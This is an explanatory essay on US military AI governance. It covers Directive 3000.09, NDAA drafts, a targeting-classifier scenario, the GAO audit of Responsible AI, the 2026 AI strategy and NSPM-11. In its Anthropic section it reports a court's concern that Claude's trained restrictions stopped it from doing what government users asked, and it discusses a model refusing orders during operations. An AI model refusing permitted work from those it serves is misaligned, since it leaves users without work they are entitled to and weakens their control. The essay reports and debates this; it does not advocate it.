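Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon reissued in January 2023, has more specific rules on stopping a weapon. Operators must have clear procedures to activate and deactivate the functions of an autonomous weapon. If the weapon cannot complete an attack within the time and area its commander intended, it must end the attack or request further input from its operator. The 2023 version also requires AI in autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to be consistent with the five principles.

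The directive's future is less certain. In June 2026 President Trump directed the military and national security agencies to speed up their adoption of AI (Weaver, 2026, *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*). According to Small Wars Journal (2026), his memorandum calls for "rigorous oversight" but does not specify who would carry it out. Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, objected that Trump's update to Directive 3000.09 would increase the risk to civilians, and asked the secretary of defense to explain its safeguards. It is unclear how much the update changes in practice. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Arms Control Association, 2026), published in the July/August issue, still referred to the 2023 directive's weapons review process as the existing one.

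A president or secretary can rewrite a directive, which is one reason some senators want these rules in a statute. Draft legislation on the website of Senator Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, would turn the governable principle into law with some changes (U.S. Senate, 2026). It gives "human operators" the ability to detect and avoid unintended consequences, and requires "a means for human intervention" to disengage or deactivate a system. It also adds "illegal" behaviour to the grounds for doing so, which would cover a system that does what its designers intended but breaks the law.

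A bill by Coons and Jack Reed, the senior Democrat on the Senate Armed Services Committee, became the basis for much of the AI section in that committee's draft of the annual defence policy act. The committee approved the draft in June 2026 by 18 votes to 9, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *Senate Panel Would Authorize New Four-Star Command for Autonomous Systems*. As the Arms Control Association describes it, the draft would require:

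- supervision by human operators, with a way to intervene or terminate
- fail-safe mechanisms for manual control
- records of the data and logic behind the selection of targets
- a central repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses

The draft would also forbid the use of AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, which the board had not proposed, but it would not forbid AI in nuclear targeting. It does not oppose autonomous weapons either, since it urges the department to "maximize uses" of the technology. Enforcement may be difficult because the Pentagon office that would test the systems in realistic conditions faces a proposed budget cut of two-thirds.

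The House version orders updates to the department's policies on autonomous weapons. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, complains in *Senate NDAA Draft Strengthens Human Oversight of Autonomous Weapons* that the House version does nothing to strengthen human control. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, who both worked on emerging capabilities at the Pentagon, take nearly the opposite view of the Senate draft. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Autonomous Weapons Debate (Still) Has a Definition Problem*, they describe it as dozens of pages of "micro-level regulation", which they blame on confusion about what an autonomous weapon is.

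*Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) indicates that by mid-October 2026 the full House had passed its bill, while the Senate version was still the committee's text. A week later, the Center for American Progress was still urging Congress, in *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*, to include strong AI safeguards in the final act.

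### A classifier that proposes targets

Suppose an air force uses an image classifier to search drone video for mobile missile launchers. The software marks likely launchers, gives each a confidence score and puts them on a list. An analyst checks the list and a commander decides which to strike. When the enemy starts hiding its launchers under tarpaulins, engineers retrain the model on new images, and the software begins listing civilian water tankers as well.

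In 2018 Google would have had to decide whether to supply the classifier at all. If the company had built it to order for planning strikes, it would have been hard to deny that the software directly facilitated injury. The case would have been less clear if the air force had adapted a general image-recognition service for itself, and Google alone would have judged it. Since February 2025 Google's principles have not ruled out either kind of work, as long as it conforms to international law and includes appropriate oversight.

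Under the EU guidelines, the air force would nominally have a human in the loop because a person approves every strike. In their checklist, the experts also ask whether the developers have taken steps against overreliance on the system. An analyst who has found the classifier's list accurate for months, and has hundreds of entries to check, may approve a tanker out of habit. The AI Act would not apply to a purely military classifier, but it would apply if a coast guard used the same software to look for smugglers.

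The OECD's 2024 clause fits the malfunction well, and under it the air force would override or repair the model. But the clause does not define "undue" harm for a case where the user means to destroy launchers and accepts some danger to people nearby. A tanker driver cannot use the OECD's provision for challenging an outcome if he does not know that a model has classified his vehicle.

The Pentagon's governable principle also applies, since nobody intended the classifier to list tankers. Switching the classifier off is technically easy, but noticing the problem is harder because all classifiers make some mistakes and the principle sets no error rate at which mistakes become "unintended behavior". Switching it off also would not bring back a missile already heading for a tanker, and the board acknowledges in a footnote that some weapons cannot be recalled.

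Directive 3000.09 probably would not help. Horowitz and Kahn point out that software that recommends targets is decision support, not a weapon system, even if its output goes to operators of autonomous weapons. They mention the Maven Smart System, which US Central Command has used during Operation Epic Fury. Under the law of war, the commander must still take feasible precautions. But the legality of the decision depends on the information available at the time, which here includes a misleading list, so a commander could act lawfully and still kill the driver.

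The draft on Coons's website covers "supporting" AI capabilities as well as weapons, and would require the department to classify each by how much human judgment it needs to limit civilian harm. If Congress also applied the committee's record-keeping rules to supporting software, investigators could trace the strike on the tanker back to the retraining.

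## How scholars, think tanks and auditors have judged the Pentagon's list

Critics mainly complain that the Pentagon's principles are too vague to rule anything out and that nobody enforces them. Defenders reply that one list has to serve hundreds of very different systems, and that weapons testing and the law of war already bind the department. For several years both sides had little evidence beyond the text. The department has since written a plan for carrying out the principles, and congressional auditors have checked its progress.

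### The first reactions

The Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, was mostly favourable. Its 2019 commentary on the board's text, *Assessing ethical AI principles in defense*, welcomed the decision to give AI weapons no exemption from the law of war and accepted the board's case for leaving "appropriate" judgment undefined.

Brookings also noted that no machine learning was involved when the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing 290 people. The case supports the board's emphasis on testing and on users who understand their equipment. It also shows that human judgment can fail catastrophically, so requiring more of it is only a partial safeguard.

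Brookings was too hopeful when it saw "much common ground" between the department and the groups seeking a treaty against fully autonomous weapons. Neither side wants weapons that run out of control, but many of those groups also object to autonomous weapons that work as designed, and the board's principles do not forbid any such weapons.

Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist who studies AI in warfare, was more sceptical when the department adopted the list. "I worry that the principles are a bit of an ethics-washing project," she said in the Associated Press article *Pentagon adopts new ethical principles for using AI in war* (2020). Ethics-washing means using the language of ethics to deflect criticism without changing one's conduct. She was worried because the word "appropriate" can be interpreted in many ways.

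Suchman was right that the word is vague, but vagueness alone does not prove ethics-washing, since no single level of judgment would suit every system the department uses. A general principle with specific rules for each class of system would work better than a fixed level. The board had proposed something similar, sorting the department's uses of AI by risk, and Brookings considered this one of the board's most consequential ideas. Whether Suchman's worry was justified therefore depends on what the department did next.

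Two longer studies followed. RAND, a research organisation that does much of its work for the US armed forces, compared military AI in the United States, China and Russia in *Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence* (2020). Mariarosaria Taddeo and colleagues (2021), in *Ethical Principles for Artificial Intelligence in National Defence*, argued that defence agencies were putting far more effort into acquiring AI than into ethical frameworks for it. They proposed five principles of their own:

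- justified and overridable uses
- just and transparent systems and processes
- human moral responsibility
- meaningful human control
- reliable AI systems

"Meaningful" is hardly more precise than "appropriate". Requiring a justification for each use is a bigger change, because the Pentagon's five principles apply after someone has decided to use AI.

None of these assessments compares the Pentagon's principles clause by clause with those of Google, the OECD and the EU. Brookings and Suchman judged the Pentagon's text alone, RAND compared countries, and Taddeo and colleagues were mainly building a new framework. In *The Governance Of AI-Driven Systems For The Military*, Zampaglione, Sanchez and Castro (2026) examined whether existing law and ethics are adequate for autonomous weapons, rather than how the Pentagon's wording compares with civilian codes. They called the rules in this area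 "contested and incomplete". The survey that Roff and her colleagues prepared for the board in 2019 is still closer to a clause-by-clause comparison.

### Existing law as a substitute for enforcement

The department's 2020 announcement named no penalty for breaking the principles. This matters less for weapons, because other rules and checks apply to them. A commander who knowingly used an indiscriminate weapon could face a court martial even if the department had no AI principles. Military lawyers also review new weapons for legality, and engineers test them.

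The answer is weaker for everything else. The law of war does not require anyone to record where a model's training data came from, and weapons reviews do not cover models used in promotion decisions. Software that only recommends targets may also go without such a review.

Even weapons reviews can struggle to keep up with AI, because a review covers the version the lawyers saw and engineers may retrain the model a month later. Wood and Hamilton (2026), in *Winning by the Rules*, treat it as a familiar point that battlefield technology changes faster than militaries can.

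### The six tenets and the 64 lines of effort

In May 2021 the deputy secretary of defense, Kathleen Hicks, reaffirmed the five principles in a memorandum and set six "foundational tenets" for putting them into practice. The programme as a whole is called Responsible AI. The tenets are:

- governance: each part of the department sets up oversight and makes clear who is accountable
- warfighter trust: training, testing and monitoring give users good reason to rely on a system
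- product and acquisition life cycle: staff manage risk from design and purchase onwards
- requirements validation: officials build Responsible AI into the formal requirements for a system
- ecosystem: the department works with allies, universities and industry
- workforce: the department trains and keeps people who can do all this

The principles describe how AI and its users should behave, while the tenets cover how to run an organisation. Requirements validation is the tenet most relevant to the complaint about vagueness. Engineers and contractors build to requirements, so a word such as "appropriate" affects a system only after someone has turned it into a requirement.

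The department's 2022 plan, the *Responsible AI Strategy and Implementation Pathway*, divided the tenets into 64 lines of effort and assigned each to an office. The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office provides guidance and policy, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress. The armed services and defence agencies do much of the remaining work. One of the first tasks they completed was appointing people to lead it. The department expected the programme to speed up AI adoption, since staff hesitate to use systems they do not trust.

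A plan this detailed is some evidence against ethics-washing, and it gave auditors specific efforts to count. Oliverio (2026) reports in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* that 29 of the 64 efforts were still incomplete in April 2026, four years after the plan. That count treats all efforts as equal, although appointing a lead is much easier than working out how to test a system that keeps learning.

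### The October 2026 audit

From September 2024 to October 2026, GAO reviewed how the department carries out and oversees its Responsible AI guidance, as a provision in a Senate report had requested. Auditors surveyed ten parts of the department about one AI project each. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026) lists them as the Army, Navy, Air Force, Space Force, Marine Corps, Special Operations Command, Cyber Command and three defence agencies. The projects included automatic target recognition and agentic AI, meaning software that carries out tasks with some independence.

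EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) gives the main results:

| Question about the project | Answers |
|---|---|
| Had the office identified operational risks? | Six yes, four no |
| Did its requirements match the Responsible AI tenets? | Four said that none did |
| Would monitoring of its outputs continue after deployment? | Seven yes, three did not know |

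The third result is the most worrying under the adopted text, because the reliable principle promises testing across a system's whole life. But where a respondent "did not know", somebody else in the same service may have had a monitoring plan. Similarly, an office that identified no risks may have looked carefully and found none, or may never have looked. The survey measures what officials reported about their projects, and a badly documented system can still work well.

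Oversight looked better on paper. All ten had taken at least one step on governance. Nine had set up, or begun to set up, oversight bodies in their guidance, and seven had done the same for oversight activities.

Ten projects are a very small sample. The department had reported 378 uses of AI by February 2026, and officials thought the real number was probably higher. Even if GAO had chosen the ten at random, a result of four in ten would be consistent with a true share anywhere from about 12% to 74%. GAO warned that the findings do not generalise to the department. They do show gaps inside large, well-funded services, so the principles do not reach every project.

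GAO's findings about the central office do not depend on the sample. A 2023 memo authorised ten Responsible AI positions there, including an AI ethicist, and by February 2026 the office had filled three. Officials thought they were unlikely to fill the rest while the office was restructuring. The Responsible AI Working Council, where different parts of the department are supposed to solve common problems, did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials blamed other work, including a toolkit for generative AI.

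Officials from four parts of the department told GAO that during the lapse they had met problems that collaboration could have eased. The Air Force, for instance, had trouble learning from others while it built its own governance structure. In the survey, the Marine Corps reported that Responsible AI tools were not available on classified systems. The Air Force complained that it could learn too little about the data and algorithms behind suppliers' proprietary models, a problem the traceable principle is supposed to prevent.

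These problems predate the present leadership's AI strategy. The council stopped meeting before President Trump returned to office, and GAO's survey closed in August 2025, almost five months before the strategy appeared. GAO recommended a charter for the council because it thought the council could lapse again without one. It also recommended action on staffing, and the department agreed to both by email.

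The office has since become harder for outsiders to follow. After Trump ordered agencies in September 2026 to call AI "super intelligence", the office became the Super Intelligence Office. Its website now names only its head and his deputy, according to Vincent (2026), in *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*. Pentagon spokespeople would not confirm who runs the Maven Smart System, the department's main AI platform for command and intelligence. The "responsible" principle does not require the department to publish names, but Congress and the people who use Maven have an interest in knowing who is responsible for the system.

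### What "Responsible AI" means since January 2026

On 9 January 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth signed an AI strategy for the Department of War (2026). Its section "Clarifying 'Responsible AI'" bars the department from using models with ideological "tuning" that interferes with truthful answers, and requires it to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". Hegseth gave officials 180 days, or until early July, to put standard "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. He also told the AI office to bring all existing AI policy guidance into line with the strategy.

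In the 2022 plan, Responsible AI meant duties for the department, such as testing systems and training staff, whereas Hegseth's section is mostly about what suppliers may build into a model or write into a contract.

Other parts of the strategy affect the principles more directly. Hegseth wants the latest models in use within 30 days of their public release, which leaves little time to test each model for each use. He lists test and evaluation among the areas where officials must remove "blockers", and he created a monthly Barrier Removal Board with authority to waive requirements that are not in a statute. Neither the five principles nor Directive 3000.09 is in a statute, so the board could in theory waive some of the safeguards that defenders of the principles rely on, though it could not waive the law of war.

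Hegseth's reason is that the United States is in a race and that moving too slowly is riskier than "imperfect alignment". That may be true of some software, particularly in offices, where mistakes do little harm and are easy to correct. Owen Daniels of CSET rejects the idea that speed and responsibility conflict. "Responsible AI should be considered the same as operationally effective AI," he told Oliverio, because testing shows users what a system can and cannot do.

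Defense One's *Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon's new AI-acceleration strategy* (2026) noted that the department's AI ethics principles were "conspicuously absent" from the strategy. It interpreted the strategy's phrase "any lawful use" to mean that AI need only meet the legal standard for any use of force, with no extra requirement for human control. But the strategy does not cancel the department's existing policy on human control, and the article warned that commanders might interpret the combination differently.

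### The dispute with Anthropic

The new contract terms conflicted with Anthropic's contracts, which prohibited the use of its AI model Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or domestic surveillance. Anthropic refused to relax these prohibitions. The department then excluded Claude from its supply chain under a 2018 law on security risks in information technology. On 25 September 2026, the federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit upheld the exclusion by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026).

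The majority worried that Claude might not work when the military needed it. Anthropic trains restrictions into the model that had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. The two sides had also disagreed about whether the contract allowed Claude's use in an overseas military operation that was already under way. The judges rejected Anthropic's free speech claim, reasoning that the department had acted because the company refused an essential contract term, not because it supports more regulation of AI.

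The law defines a supply chain risk as the risk that someone may sabotage a product, "maliciously introduce unwanted function" or otherwise manipulate it. Anthropic argues that a supplier which openly states its limits does none of these things. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) summarises the company's petition for a rehearing. In it, Anthropic says the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without evidence of hostility or bad motive, and conflicts with a California federal court's decision on a parallel designation.

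Anthropic filed the petition on 13 October. Morse (2026) thinks the full court will probably take the case, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 20 November).

Either the department or a supplier could cite the Pentagon's own principles. A commander would hardly call a model reliable if it refused an order during an operation. But the reliable principle also limits the department to defined uses that it has tested, and a supplier may have good reason to think its model is unfit for some of them. The department can fairly say that elected officials and the law, not a company, should decide how the armed forces fight. But few laws deal specifically with autonomous weapons, so limiting a model to "lawful" uses still permits a good deal that a cautious engineer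 would not.

Hegseth's contract terms exclude usage restrictions like the weapons pledge that Google made in 2018 and dropped in 2025. A supplier can still publish ethical principles, but it cannot use them to limit what the Pentagon does with a product bought under those terms.

### Whether the five principles still apply

No public document has rescinded the five principles, though Hegseth's strategy does not mention them. In October 2026 GAO still described Responsible AI as the approach that "implements DOD AI Ethical Principles".

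President Trump's directive of 5 June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), does not mention them either. It sets out four "pillars" for AI in national security: adoption, adaptation, assurance and accountability. Several of its provisions overlap with the Pentagon's list:

| Pentagon's principle | Nearest provision in the June 2026 directive |
|---|---|
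| Responsible | Commanders and agency heads remain accountable for respecting civil liberties and privacy |
| Equitable | No AI that embeds "ideological bias"; nothing on unintended bias |
| Traceable | Training in what AI can and cannot do; nothing on auditable data or methods |
| Reliable | Systems must be reliable and robust, with testing and evaluation |
| Governable | Systems must be controllable, so that staff can monitor them and take corrective action |

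The directive is stricter than the adopted text on one point, robustness. It defines this as maintaining performance in varied circumstances, "including outside intended operating conditions", whereas the adopted text promises testing only within defined uses. The directive also refers to the privacy of American citizens, which the five principles omit. *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), from the Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group, calls such assurances "lip service". By its own terms, the directive creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court.

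Trump rescinded a 2024 memorandum by President Biden "and associated guidance". That phrase probably doesn't cover the five principles, which came out more than four years before the memorandum. But the directive also requires the department to update all relevant policies to match it and review them every year. The principles therefore remain in force but rank below two newer sets of instructions. Officials will presumably follow the newer instructions where they conflict with the principles.

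The directive widens the contract dispute. Agencies must ensure that no company can disable an AI system that troops depend on or block its use. They must also end contracts with firms that repeatedly violate the new policy, though they can grant exceptions of up to a year. The law firm Crowell & Moring expects the four pillars to become contract requirements, according to *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026). The Pentagon has other suppliers. In May it announced agreements with eight leading AI companies to use their technology on classified networks, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI*.

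### Who checks the other three texts

Google judges its own compliance. It publishes regular progress reports on its AI work but chooses what goes into them. Developers who use the EU experts' checklist do not have to show anyone their answers, though the AI Act has since added regulators and fines for many civilian systems. The OECD monitors how governments carry out its Recommendation and reports to its Council, but it does not inspect individual AI systems and cannot penalise a government that ignores the Recommendation.

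The Pentagon's list has had closer outside scrutiny than any of these voluntary texts. GAO questioned officials about particular projects and published the unflattering answers. The department's inspector general has also examined how its AI office governs and buys AI, in *Evaluation of the Effectiveness of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office* (2025). By the time the report appeared, the office had carried out one of the two recommendations and agreed to act on the other. Neither watchdog can force the department to comply, but Congress can, by writing a recommendation into law or attaching conditions to the budget.
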